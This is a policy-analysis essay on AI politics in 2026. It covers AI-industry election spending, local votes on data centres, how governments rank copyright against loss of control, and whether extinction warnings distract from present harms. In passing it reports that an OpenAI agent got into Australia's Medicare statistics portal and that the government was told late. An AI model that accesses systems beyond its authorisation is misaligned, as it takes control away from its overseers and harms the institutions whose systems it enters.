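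Winning the race hurt Leading the Future. The contest mobilised advocates of AI safety, Brockman's second donation fell through, and Ron Conway, the only Democratic donor the group had named, distanced himself from it in October. Both networks then largely stayed out of close contests. Sledge found that only 5% of their direct spending up to late October had gone to contested general-election races. Campaign finance observers told him that the funds had noticed how unpopular AI had become.

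White (2026) seems to contradict this in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, where she found that nearly three-quarters of the industries' money went to competitive races. But her total includes spending by the cryptocurrency industry, whose main fund alone spent $166 million. The crypto and AI funds together lost nine of the twelve competitive races called by the morning after the election. Those defeats don't show how voters judged AI, because most of the money was from crypto and Republicans were losing almost everywhere.

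Spending on a winning candidate did not reliably secure that candidate's agreement. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, who won the governorship of Florida but came out in favour of state AI rules that the fund's donors oppose. Ben McAdams of Utah, one of its main beneficiaries in the House, called for federal guardrails. Public First helped to elect Scott Wiener, who wrote several Californian AI laws and will now sit in Congress, but he was committed to regulation long before the fund backed him.

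### How many data-centre measures passed?

On 3 November Democrats won both chambers of Congress, and voters in ten states decided dozens of local measures on data centres, the buildings full of computers that train and run AI systems. Nearly all went against the industry, though published totals range from 33 to 46.

The lowest figure, 33, comes from an unfinished count. Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms* reported early on 4 November that 33 of 45 restrictive measures had passed, six more were on course to pass, one had failed and five places had not reported. These numbers came from the website Data Centers on the Ballot. Later articles, including *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* (Landes, 2026), repeated the 33 without the other counts.

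The man who built the website has since published a fuller count. *Data Center Doldrums* (Lundry, 2026) reports that the side that wanted restrictions won 46 of 47 measures, with 73% of roughly 260,000 votes. In 13 of those wins, voters rejected a measure that would have allowed a data centre.

A separate list by Ballotpedia, an online encyclopedia of elections, and the broadcaster CNBC has 41 measures. Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections* compared it with the early count and noted that trackers differ. National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) confirms that voters chose new limits in 40 of the 41. Both lists have 21 measures in Ohio and the same single defeat, in Harwood, North Dakota, so the extra six on Lundry's list presumably come from other states. Voters therefore chose limits in 40 or 46 cases, depending on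 the list, and "over 40" is correct only for Lundry's.

### Where the 56% comes from

After the election, many articles claimed that 56% of voters called AI and data centres a "crucial or major factor" in their vote for Congress. The figure comes from the NBC News exit poll, which Crowell & Moring cite as "one exit poll". In *Voters fiercely reject data centers*, Nazzaro and Frazin report that 23% of voters called the issue crucial and 33% called it major.

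CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) also reports that AI data centres were a major factor for over half of voters. CBS and NBC were most likely describing the same interviews, in which case their reports are a single finding. The research firm SSRS ran the exit polls for a consortium of media organisations, according to Asianet Newsable's *Voters Send Sharp Warning As Economic Anxiety Shapes Outcomes* (2026), and both networks report that 76% opposed a data centre in their community.

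The figure is real, but people read too much into it. Voters in that poll could call any number of issues major, and about nine in ten said so of corruption and of the cost of living. Lundry describes a survey by the firm TrueDot.ai that shows how much the wording matters. The firm asked a random half of its sample how much candidates' positions on data centres had influenced their vote, and 57% said "a lot" or "some". It first asked the other half whether those positions had influenced them at all, and only 33% ended up saying so. When the same survey asked for the single most important issue, 3% chose data centres. OpenAI paid for the survey and would have liked a low number, but a random split is hard to rig, and the 24-point gap comes from the wording alone.

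The larger difficulty is that the NBC question covered both AI and data centres, so people worried about their electricity bills and people worried about runaway AI agents would both count towards the 56%.

### Electricity bills or loss of control?

The local votes suggest that most people were thinking about their own surroundings. Many of the measures set a limit on power demand, usually 25 megawatts, or imposed a temporary pause. Neither would make a frontier model safer, since a developer can train the same model in another county. A Stockton University poll of New Jersey voters, which Lundry cites, also found more opposition to data centres closer to home, a pattern that fear of AI itself would not explain. Voters split 40% to 40% on data centres nationally, but 52% opposed them in New Jersey and 65% in their own town.

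Some people who oppose data centres cite AI itself, though seldom as their first reason. In TrueDot's survey, 23% named electricity bills as their main worry and 15% named harms from AI. *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026), a Talking Points Memo article by academic survey researchers, reports an August survey in which 1,000 adults answered in their own words. The environment was mentioned by 28%, distrust of AI or its industry by 13%, and utility costs by 10%. The surveys differ on how much bills matter, which weakens Lundry's claim that the election was about affordability, but they found similar levels of concern about AI itself. Those levels include people thinking of jobs or deepfakes, so the share thinking of loss of control must be smaller.

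CBS News found that voters who expect AI to do more harm than good tend to oppose data centres nearby. A data centre is one of the few parts of the AI industry that a town can vote on, so some people may have used the vote to express a wider dislike of AI, though we can't tell from the ballots how many did.

### What politicians did about it

Politicians changed course on data centres before anyone voted. Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, said in 2025 that his state would be the "epicenter of AI development". In 2026 he announced that it would stop issuing new permits for data centres. When the advocacy group Public Citizen found that the state was still issuing some permits, the state shut down the automatic system that issued them, according to Nazzaro and Frazin. This response to public pressure, which had nothing to do with misalignment, is the easiest to document of those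 described here.

Despite the reversal, Abbott lost to Gina Hinojosa, a Democrat who promised a moratorium. In Ohio, Sherrod Brown won a Senate seat after calling his opponent "the face of data centers". It is unclear how many votes either of them gained from the issue. CBS News (2026) found that Brown won among opponents of data centres, but also by a wide margin among voters who rated the economy badly, and these are often the same people. The survey in Talking Points Memo found that opponents of data centres were more likely to support Democrats, even after accounting for party, ideology and demographics. It can't rule out that people chose a Democrat first and then adopted the candidate's view of data centres.

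Some winners did talk about the larger danger. Senator Jon Ossoff of Georgia mentioned the risk of human extinction in his victory speech, and William Lawrence of Michigan, who built his House campaign on opposing local data centres, also called for a pause in AI development. Manny Rutinel won a House seat in Colorado partly on his record of regulating AI, but the best-known law he sponsored there dealt with discrimination by automated systems rather than this danger.

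Other Democrats have treated the result as a mandate on AI generally. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler (2026), in *Dems made Big Tech a foil*, quote Casar calling it an "early tremor of a much bigger AI earthquake". Representative Yassamin Ansari responded to the victory by demanding a pause in advanced AI development, a federal department for AI and a permanent ban on superintelligence. Landes objects that a town voting against a data center is deciding on permits and costs, and that reading the vote as support for such a ban misrepresents both. The ballots and polls support him, although politicians can still act as if voters had given them that mandate.

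The newly elected Congress does not sit until January 2027, so the election cannot yet have affected its votes. On 9 November the outgoing Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill on permits for building projects that would also protect electricity customers from the costs of data centres. Its sponsors had introduced it in September, so the election may only have sped it up. The Sanders and Casar bill to ban superintelligence, also introduced in September, is still in committee.

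## Where does it stand beside copyright and other issues on policy agendas?

Almost every government lists copyright as an AI issue. Fewer list loss of control, and officials often put it under a broader heading such as national security. But governments have not always acted on copyright first. In November 2026, Australia promised safety rules for frontier AI while its copyright policy was still undecided.

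The table below compares four documents with different legal weight. The House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *The governance of artificial intelligence* (2023) was advice to ministers. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary but gives companies one way to comply with a binding law. The White House framework of 20 March 2026 is a list of requests to Congress and creates no legal obligations, as ZwillGen's *White House AI Policy Framework* (2026) points out. Australia's announcement of 10 November 2026 outlines a law that the government has yet to draft, according to Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026).

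| Document | Loss of control | Copyright | Duties on developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commons committee report, 2023 | Only as part of "existential" risk, the last of twelve challenges | Eighth of the twelve challenges | None; the committee asked for an AI bill |
| EU code of practice, 2025 | One of four named systemic risks | A chapter of its own | Signatories follow the code; others must meet the same legal duties in another way |
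| White House framework, March 2026 | In none of the seven headings; national security is the closest topic | A heading of its own, with the training question left to the courts | None unless Congress legislates |
| Australian announcement, November 2026 | Not named; one of the six duties covers "serious risks", not yet defined, and a review released the same day names misaligned behaviour | Absent | None until parliament passes the law |

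### The British bill that has not appeared

The Commons committee listed twelve challenges and wanted the government to address them all. It gave existential risk slightly more space than copyright but made a much weaker demand about it. The committee wrote that policy must establish the rights of creators and that "these rights must be enforced". On existential risk, it wrote that some people think AI is a major threat to human life and that, "if that is a possibility", governance needs to protect national security.

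Most of the dangers under that heading also did not involve loss of control. Two witnesses, Jess Whittlestone and Richard Moulange, had warned about new biological or chemical weapons, unintended escalation and weaker nuclear deterrence, which mostly involve people using AI or armed forces relying on it. The clearest reference to loss of control was a quotation from Ian Hogarth, the chair of the government's AI taskforce, about a force "beyond our control or understanding". The committee seems to have been unconvinced. Elsewhere in the report, it said that nobody should see AI as creating "sentient machines capable of self-improvement and independent decisions", although AI systems now make some decisions independently.

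The copyright dispute the committee described was already under way. In February 2023 the government had withdrawn a plan to let anyone copy protected works to extract data from them, after the creative industries objected. UK law had allowed this for non-commercial research since 2014. The Intellectual Property Office was drafting a voluntary code, and ministers said they might legislate if it failed. Jamie Njoku-Goodwin, then head of the trade body UK Music, wanted AI companies to buy licences and said he had no evidence of any company asking for one.

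The talks on the code collapsed early in 2024. In its final report that May, the committee kept its list of twelve challenges and drew attention to the growing volume of copyright litigation, according to the law firm BTO (2024).

The Labour government elected that July tried again in December 2024, proposing to let companies train AI on copyrighted works unless the owners opted out. Paul McCartney, Elton John and Dua Lipa led the campaign against the plan, and more than 1,000 musicians released a silent album in protest, according to International Business Times UK's *Australia Weighs the AI Copyright Exemption Britain Scrapped* (2026).

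The campaign's allies in parliament tried to use the Data (Use and Access) Bill, which was mostly about other uses of data. Beeban Kidron, a film director who sits in the House of Lords, proposed an amendment that would have made AI companies disclose which copyrighted works they had used. The Lords voted for versions of it several times in May and June 2025, and each time the Commons, where the government has a large majority, removed it. The bill became law in June without the disclosure duty. Kidron's side instead got a requirement that ministers publish a report on copyright and AI, with an economic assessment, within nine months.

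Months of fighting secured only a report, but the report came with a deadline. The government presented it under the Act in March 2026, according to TechRound. On 18 March Liz Kendall, the technology secretary, confirmed that the government no longer favoured the opt-out plan, which she said had been "overwhelmingly rejected by the vast majority of the creative industries".

Existing UK copyright law still applies, but it has a large gap. A company generally needs permission to copy protected works in the UK for commercial training, but it can train a model elsewhere and sell it in the UK. Getty Images dropped the training part of its case against the developer Stability AI because it couldn't show that the training had happened in the UK. In November 2025 it lost most of what remained.

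The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee (2026) reported in March on its inquiry into AI and copyright. It rejected a broad copyright exception for AI training and asked the government for a final position within a year, according to Webb and Gillie of the law firm Burges Salmon. UK Music wants ministers to go further and rule out any revival of the opt-out plan.

Loss of control has had no such deadline. Labour's 2024 manifesto promised binding rules for the handful of companies developing the most powerful models, and ministers first planned a short bill requiring those companies to submit their models for testing. In June 2025 the Guardian reported that ministers had delayed the bill by at least a year in favour of a larger one that would also deal with copyright. The government's AI update of September 2026 listed no frontier AI bill.

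Copyright explains only part of the delay. The short bill was already behind schedule by early 2025, when ministers reportedly wanted to align with the new Trump administration. Adding copyright to the bill probably delayed it further, because a narrow testing requirement for a few companies then depended on settling a dispute that involved the country's publishers and record labels. Ministers have had no preferred way to settle that dispute since March 2026.

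### How the EU kept the subjects apart

The EU's code has separate chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The AI Act requires every developer that places a general-purpose model on the EU market to have a copyright policy and to publish a summary of its training data. Most must also document how the model works. The copyright and transparency chapters explain how to meet these requirements. The safety chapter, which covers loss of control, applies only to models with systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations.

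A small company with a modest model must therefore meet copyright duties but need not assess the risk of loss of control. If the company releases the model as free and open-source, it is exempt from much of the documentation but not from the copyright duties.

The EU could write a copyright chapter because it had already decided the question that Britain is still stuck on. A 2019 directive lets companies copy works for data mining, including for commercial purposes, if they have lawful access and the owner has not opted out. The chapter is mostly about how to respect those opt-outs. Developers who sign it agree, for example, to follow machine-readable opt-outs and not to get round paywalls when they collect data. People still dispute whether the 2019 rule was meant to cover training chatbots, and many authors' and publishers' groups said the code protected them too weakly.

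OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the whole code in summer 2025, although Google complained that parts of it might depart from EU copyright law. Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the safety chapter. It said that it supported AI safety, but that other parts of the code were "profoundly detrimental to innovation" and that the copyright provisions were an overreach.

Meta signed none of the chapters. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, objected to the code as a whole, saying it created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act.

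Both companies must still comply with the Act, even though they refused to sign. The European Commission said that xAI would have to show by other means that it met the Act's transparency and copyright requirements, and Meta has to do the same for every duty that applies to it. Dividing the code into separate chapters did get xAI's signature on the safety commitments. Judging by what xAI said about the rest of the code, it would probably have refused to sign if it had been offered only the whole.

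### Seven headings in Washington

President Trump had ordered the White House framework in December 2025. His executive order told two of his advisers to prepare recommendations for a uniform federal policy, according to CSET's *A new framework to create alignment on national AI legislation*. The framework asks Congress to act in seven areas, according to the law firm ZwillGen: child protection, effects on communities, intellectual property, free speech, innovation, workforce development and the preemption of state laws.

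The administration said it believed that training AI on copyrighted works was lawful. It acknowledged that others disagreed, and it wanted the courts to decide. It also asked Congress to consider letting rights holders bargain collectively with AI companies without breaking antitrust law.

Leaving the question to judges had a practical effect because dozens of cases were already before them. In June 2025, two federal judges in San Francisco had ruled for Anthropic and Meta on whether training on books was fair use, the US rule that allows some copying without permission. The judges gave different reasons, and one wrote that this kind of training would be illegal in many circumstances. Higher courts will eventually have to choose between their views.

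DLA Piper's *White House releases the National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) does not include loss of control in its list of topics. The closest item is "mitigating national security concerns", which could cover an AI agent that breaks into computers without being told to, but could equally cover a foreign spy using a chatbot. Under this item, the administration mainly asked that security agencies have the expertise to understand frontier models. This would give the agencies more work but would not require developers to keep their systems under control.

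Omitting loss of control from the framework has more serious consequences than declining to legislate on copyright. If Congress does nothing about copyright, the courts will still settle the question, but no comparable set of cases will decide what precautions a developer must take against losing control of an agent. Several states have begun to regulate catastrophic risk, but Crossan, Franco and Serafino (2026), in *White House Releases a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, list "targeted federal preemption" among the framework's priorities. They also note that the White House warned against vague standards and open-ended liability. A rule on loss of control is especially open to that objection because nobody can say in advance exactly what the harm would look like. The framework predates the Hugging Face breach by four months, so the omission is evidence only of what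 the administration thought important in March.

Two days before the White House published its framework, Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, released a discussion draft called the Trump America AI Act. The law firm Alston & Bird found that the draft generally shared the framework's priorities but differed on copyright and developers' liability, and in proposing to repeal Section 230, the law that protects websites from liability for what their users post.

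The two took opposite positions on copyright. Under Blackburn's draft, training on protected works without permission would not have counted as fair use, which would have settled the question in creators' favour instead of leaving it to the courts. Nashville, the centre of American country music, is in her state, and she has long sided with songwriters. The draft would also have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent foreseeable harm. It included a federal programme, borrowed from an earlier bipartisan bill, to test advanced systems, including for loss-of-control scenarios.

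A Republican senator explicitly mentioned loss of control in a draft bill that carried the president's name, in the same week that the White House gave the issue no heading. But the draft also covered so many other disputes that hardly any company or legislator could have supported all of it.

### Why copyright gets firmer promises

The usual explanation is that copyright has identifiable claimants. The writers who settled with Anthropic, for example, could name their books and the company that had copied them. Creators also belong to trades that were organised long before chatbots. UK Music says that its sector employs 220,000 people and generates £8 billion a year, and ministers can use such figures to make a case to the Treasury.

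People don't know whether loss of control would harm them, and experts disagree widely about how likely it is. In 1965 the economist Mancur Olson argued that small groups with a lot at stake organise more easily than large groups whose members each lose a little. Loss of control is an odd case for his theory, because each person could lose everything, but the chance seems small or distant to most people. Lobbying against it also brings no private advantage, since shutdown procedures would protect campaigners no more than anyone else, whereas a songwriter who campaigns for licences may get paid.

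If policy agendas followed public opinion, loss of control would rank above copyright on most of them. In polls, fewer Americans expected AI to harm the creative arts than expected it to harm privacy or jobs, and a large majority wanted the government to keep AI under human control.

### Australia reversed the order

Australia fitted this explanation well in July 2026. On 15 July, the day before Hugging Face disclosed its breach, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese used his speech *AI in Australia's interests* to announce national AI standards that the government would write into law. He said no company should train AI on Australian work without the artist's control, including control of the price, and called anything less "theft".

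Albanese's plans for data centres were even more detailed. Owners of future large centres would have to pay for new power supply and put at least as much energy into the grid as they took out. When he met state leaders in August, he again stressed water, power prices and location in discussing the new laws (Prime Minister of Australia, *Press conference*).

Albanese's speech did not mention loss of control. He discussed chatbots and children, and extremists using AI for propaganda, but said the government did not aim to legislate for "every possible eventuality or risk". The Prime Minister's accompanying release, *AI in Australia's interests*, promised priorities for consumer safety within weeks. This was in keeping with earlier policy. In 2025 the government dropped plans for a dedicated AI law and relied on existing laws and voluntary standards, according to Information Age's *Govt to introduce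 AI, data centre laws in policy pivot*.

By then, an OpenAI agent had got into the Medicare statistics portal, but the government did not know. OpenAI told the government only in September, in a message to a generic inbox that staff checked once a day, according to The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026).

A parliamentary committee set up in August sent Australian Prime Minister Anthony Albanese its early advice on 12 October. Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026) reports that the committee wanted independent experts inside the leading AI companies and a review of copyright. Four weeks later the government promised six safety duties for frontier companies and a regulator to enforce them. The law firm Piper Alderman found that each duty matched a recommendation in the committee's letter, but that the announcement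 did not mention copyright or whether companies must disclose their training data. The firm thought this unsurprising in an announcement about safety, and noted that the same legislation could still cover copyright.

Part of this supports the usual explanation. Loss of control had lacked an identifiable victim until the breach, and the victim was the government itself. The review of the incident, released on the same day as the six duties, recommended considering mandatory reports on misaligned behaviour. An Australian government review seems unlikely to have made that recommendation in July.

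But copyright stalled even though it had identifiable claimants throughout, because AI companies are organised too and can offer investment the government wants. Ann O'Leary of OpenAI said the company could not build a training centre under current Australian law, and a Treasury briefing said Anthropic would tie investment to clear copyright rules, according to International Business Times UK. Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, denied that OpenAI had issued an ultimatum. The government's own aims are also in tension. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Office of AI* says the new office's job is to "unlock AI training in Australia" and, in the next sentence, to set strong copyright protections.

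In October 2025 Australia's attorney-general ruled out a copyright exemption for AI training. Less than a year later, her department showed rights holders slides with two options, both of which would let companies train on online material unless its owner opted out. Under one, companies would pay a central body or deal with the groups that collect royalties. Under the other, they would owe nothing more once they had reached a set number of deals with rights holders. Michaelia Cash, the opposition's legal affairs spokeswoman, dismissed this as a data-mining exception with an opt-out "bolted on", International Business Times UK reports. Legal 500's *Australia's AI Copyright Challenges* (2026) describes the same consultation more favourably, as a search for paid licensing in place of an exception.

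Creators' groups objected quickly. In a letter to Albanese on 2 November, the Digital Creators Coalition (2026) quoted his "theft" remark and accused the government of reversing its position with no change in the facts. The government announced its safety rules eight days later, and they contained no provisions favouring either side.

The safety rules met less resistance. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told the committee in October that the company would support mandatory reporting of incidents like the one in June. The way OpenAI had reported that incident left it little choice. It is also easy to support a duty that nobody has defined. Piper Alderman notes that the open questions include which companies count as frontier developers, what a "serious risk" is and how large the penalties will be. In the copyright dispute, the companies are already fighting because they can estimate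 what they would have to pay. Some of them may well oppose the safety rules too when a draft appears.

Having claimants seems to get an issue onto the agenda and produce definite promises, but governments may not keep them. Existing law is also not always as useful to claimants as it looks. Lilly Brown, who runs the Aboriginal publisher Magabala Books, says that Meta scraped 37 of its titles, and she can name them all. In Te Ao Māori News' *Indigenous creatives facing ‘double colonisation’ at the hands of AI* (2026), she says that Australia lacks laws that would let the publisher hold such companies to account. As in Britain, one obstacle is that developers can train their models abroad and still sell the product in Australia.

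Australia is only one case, and it is unusual because few governments have had an AI agent misbehave in their own health system. A breach at a private company might not have changed the order of issues on the policy agenda.

### Should one bill cover both?

Australia may now try to address copyright and AI safety in the same law, which Britain has failed to do. Albanese said in the Prime Minister of Australia's *Radio interview* that the legislated standards will include recognition of artists' work. The safety duties and the rules for data centres are due to go into the same law. The parliamentary committee's final report makes 46 recommendations covering all of these subjects, according to Piper Alderman's *Australia’s AI Inquiry* (2026). The government plans to introduce the legislation early in 2027.

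A combined bill has advantages for people worried about loss of control. Parliaments have little time and may never debate a bill on frontier safety alone. Musicians and authors would also bring fame and an organised following, which safety campaigners mostly lack. In 2025, Kidron's side attached its cause to someone else's bill. It lost every important vote in the Commons but secured the deadline by which ministers had to explain themselves.

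Copyright decisions can also affect safety policy. The Australian committee wanted companies to give security agencies early access to new models as a condition of training them in Australia. That condition gives Australia leverage only if companies want to train there, and OpenAI says they can't under present copyright law. A government that decides copyright without considering safety could therefore give up its best leverage, or never gain it. The committee's final report partly addresses this by suggesting that companies training abroad could meet the same safety requirements through the international network of AI safety institutes.

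However, a combined bill can move only as fast as its most disputed part, which in both Britain and Australia is copyright. It also invites trades. A minister who needs the companies to accept payments to artists might offer them weaker testing requirements, and the artists would have no particular reason to object. A copyright duty also has to cover anyone who trains on other people's work, while the safety duties governments have proposed cover only a handful of developers, so small companies with no interest in frontier safety would end up lobbying on a bill that contains it.

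Whether to combine safety and copyright in one bill depends on which one needs help to pass. In Britain before 2025, safety was the simpler subject and had a manifesto promise behind it, so the safety bill had little to gain from being joined to copyright and probably lost time. Australian ministers are in a similar position now. They have publicly committed to the six safety duties, while creators will wait months to learn what the copyright rules might look like. Separate bills, or one bill whose parts parliament can pass separately, would keep that delay from holding up the safety duties. Creators have more reason to want a single bill, because a government in a hurry to pass its safety rules would then have to settle with them first.

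## Does talk of AI escaping control draw attention from present harms?

Since 2023, researchers who study bias, labour and surveillance have feared that warnings about future AI would draw attention from the harm AI already does. Australia provided a possible example in November 2026, when the government promised safety rules for frontier AI while artists were still waiting for the copyright dispute to be resolved. Polling experiments and counts of new laws give this fear little support. It is better supported by what governments discuss at summits and what they pay their experts to study.

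### The objection

The pause letter of March 2023 cited *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper on the harms of large language models. Its authors rejected the letter in a reply published on 31 March by the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR, 2023). They said the letter addressed none of the harms already under way, such as the exploitation of workers, the theft of data and the growing power of a few companies. They supported some of its proposals, including watermarks on synthetic media, but they also wanted rules that would make companies disclose their training data and take responsibility for their products' output. They wanted artists, gig workers and migrants to have a say.

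Margaret Mitchell, who co-wrote the paper, said that ignoring active harms was "a privilege that some of us don't have", according to Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*. Emily Bender, who also co-wrote it, argued with Alex Hanna in Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype* that corporate laboratories were steering regulators towards imaginary scenarios. The dangers they listed included wrongful arrests, wage theft by management software and discrimination in health care.

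Suppose the police arrest a man because face-recognition software matched him wrongly, and he has no lobby to press his case. A minister with an hour a week for AI can spend it on him or on the risk of human extinction. The minister will always choose extinction, even if it is unlikely, because no number of wrongful arrests is as bad as everybody dying. The company that sold the software escapes notice, and the minister asks the heads of AI companies for advice on extinction. Nature's June 2023 editorial *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today* complained that governments turn to company heads for this advice, and added that fear of an all-powerful machine encourages countries to race to build one.

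Not everyone who wanted more attention to present harms thought this way. In the same month, FAccT, the Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency, issued a statement urging policymakers to use existing tools against biased and inaccurate algorithms. Over 150 people signed at first, including two former White House advisers, according to VentureBeat's *Former White House advisors and tech researchers co-sign new statement*, and the list later passed 250. The signers include Timnit Gebru, another of the "Stochastic Parrots" authors, as well as David Krueger and Roman Yampolskiy, who both warn of extinction. The statement does not mention extinction, so people on both sides could sign it.

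The objection holds only if attention to AI is limited, the warnings take some of it away from present harms, and policy then follows that attention, to the benefit of the companies. Attention is certainly limited, but the total given to AI isn't fixed. Time spent on runaway agents could replace time spent on pensions or defence, and a frightening story about AI could make people more curious about its other faults.

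### Do the warnings change what people worry about?

The best evidence on this question comes from *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025), which reports three online experiments run between February and June 2024. The 10,800 participants were recruited from the survey platform Prolific, and none took part twice. Study 1 had 3,000 Americans, Study 2 had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and Study 3 had 4,800 Americans.

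In each study, one group read five headlines with opening lines about AI as a threat to humanity, one read about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, and one read about benefits. A control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that differences in tone would not affect the answers. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how large their impact would be.

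The table shows how ratings changed among people who read the extinction headlines. The P values are adjusted because the researchers tested many hypotheses, and a value below 0.05 conventionally counts as significant.

| What participants rated | Study | Scale | Change | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | Under 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
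| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| Capability to cause immediate harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | Under 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

If the warnings distracted people, the figures for immediate harm should be negative. Only one is, in Study 2, and it narrowly misses significance. Study 3 did not reproduce it, and its results make a true fall of more than about 0.2 points unlikely. The comparison is imperfect because half the participants in Study 2 were British, and Study 2 participants each rated one statement per category, while those in Study 3 rated them all. In every group in Study 3, participants thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harm than existential harm, and more likely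 to do so.

The experiments are good evidence that a handful of headlines does not make people forget about bias or jobs, but they can't show what months of such headlines would do. Participants could also rate every risk as worrying, whereas a legislator with time for only one bill has to choose. Hoes made a more cautious claim than her paper's title when she told the University of Zurich that talk of long-term risks does not "automatically" reduce attention to present ones. No independent team seems to have repeated the experiments, and the fieldwork took place before the breaches of 2026.

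Campaigners have found it hard to rouse people by talking about extinction. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages on 1,063 people and recommended talking about jobs, relationships and mental health instead. Several of them work for organisations that want the public to mobilise over AI, so they had good reason to hope that warnings of extinction would work.

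### What newspapers print

Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, analysed 16,312 English-language articles from 27 countries that described negative effects of AI between January 2022 and October 2024. Existential risks, including misalignment, appeared in about 7% of them. Economic risks appeared in 25%, privacy in 14% and discrimination in 13%. Environmental harm was the most neglected present problem, at under 2%, but it is hard to blame coverage of existential risks for that when they also received little attention.

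These percentages are rough because a language model sorted the articles, and its agreement with human coders was mediocre. The researchers also could not collect most of the articles they found, often because of paywalls. The same team used a different set of categories in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025), and the sorting worked much better. Of the US articles, 37% covered socioeconomic and environmental risks, 31% misuse, 20% discrimination, and 20% safety failures and limitations. The last category includes ordinary malfunctions as well as loss of control.

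More recent coverage seems similar. *Disappointment or hype?* (2026), a study of three leading US dailies, found more emphasis on everyday uses and current impacts than on speculative futures. None of these studies covers the months after the Hugging Face breach, when loss of control presumably took up far more space.

A share of coverage also doesn't show whether one subject displaced another. *Attention on existential risk from AI likely hasn't …*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum from late 2023, looked for displacement in Google searches by estimating how interest in extinction affected interest in other topics. Its author works in AI governance and leans towards the people worried about extinction. For most topics, the effect was indistinguishable from zero. In the model, a rise of one standard deviation in interest in extinction raised interest in Emily Bender by 0.4, the largest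 effect, and lowered interest in copyright by 0.3, the largest fall. The fall would fit the artists' complaint, but searches for copyright rose over the whole period, and the author concedes that the model is too simple to trust far.

The post also found no sign that funding had fallen. In August 2023, the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased software, $1.33 million over three years. In 2021, it had given the group $0.57 million over five years. But foundations decide slowly, so the 2023 grant may have been in preparation before the warnings spread.

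### What legislatures pass

State lawmaking in the US offers little evidence that talk of AI escaping control draws attention from present harms. MultiState's *2025 State of State AI Policy* counts 144 new state AI laws in 2025. Of these, 28 put specific duties on private developers or deployers, and only two, in California and New York, were safety laws for frontier models.

By 1 July 2026 the states had passed another 109 AI laws and 28 on data centres, according to Tech Policy Press' *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (2026). Chatbots were the most common subject. Engine's *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026) reports close to 100 chatbot bills in 34 states, at least a dozen of which became law. IAPP's *Five trends in the new state AI legislative session* (2026) reports that legislators were turning to separate bills for particular harms, such as those in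 health care and employment, while broad AI acts became rarer.

Counting laws gives a minor disclosure rule the same weight as a major statute, so two laws on frontier AI could matter more than twenty narrow ones. Still, if the risk of extinction had dominated legislators' attention, they would probably have written more than two laws about it in a year.

President Biden's executive order of October 2023, the first big federal measure after that year's warnings, dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and job losses as well as the most powerful models. Joy Buolamwini, the founder of the Algorithmic Justice League, called the order "quite comprehensive".

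At the Bletchley summit in November 2023, three of the four roundtables on risk dealt with subjects related to extinction, and the fourth covered democracy, human rights and fairness together. The organisers said that other international bodies and national governments were better placed to handle present harms. This division of labour is sensible if those bodies do the work, but a summit gets more attention from heads of government and the press than they do.

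Janet Haven, of the Data & Society Research Institute, told US senators that no real-world evidence justified giving the existential threat from AI their "undivided attention". The House of Lords similarly said that apocalyptic fears must not distract policymakers, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*.

### Do companies gain from the warnings?

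The suspicion is reasonable, because a company that calls its product dangerous is also calling it powerful, and its executives become the natural people to consult. But *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), a philosophical analysis of such claims, argues that ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the investment boom and the worry. The paper grants that executives who resist regulation while promoting self-regulation could distract from present harms. Hanna and Bender had such a case in mind when they dismissed AI companies' 2023 commitments to the White House as "toothless".

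Many AI companies fought the legislation that followed the warnings, which suggests that the warnings did not reliably serve the industry. In 2024 OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed California's SB 1047, a safety bill for frontier AI models that the governor vetoed. In March 2025 OpenAI asked the White House to shield companies from state rules on frontier models if they worked voluntarily with the federal government. OpenAI's president also helped finance Leading the Future's campaign for light federal rules.

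Some executives have also found the distraction argument useful. In November 2023 Nick Clegg, then Meta's head of global affairs, warned against letting speculative predictions crowd out "proximate challenges". The forum post quotes his remark alongside those of Meta's usual critics. A company that sells chatbots has no obvious interest in rules for current or future ones.

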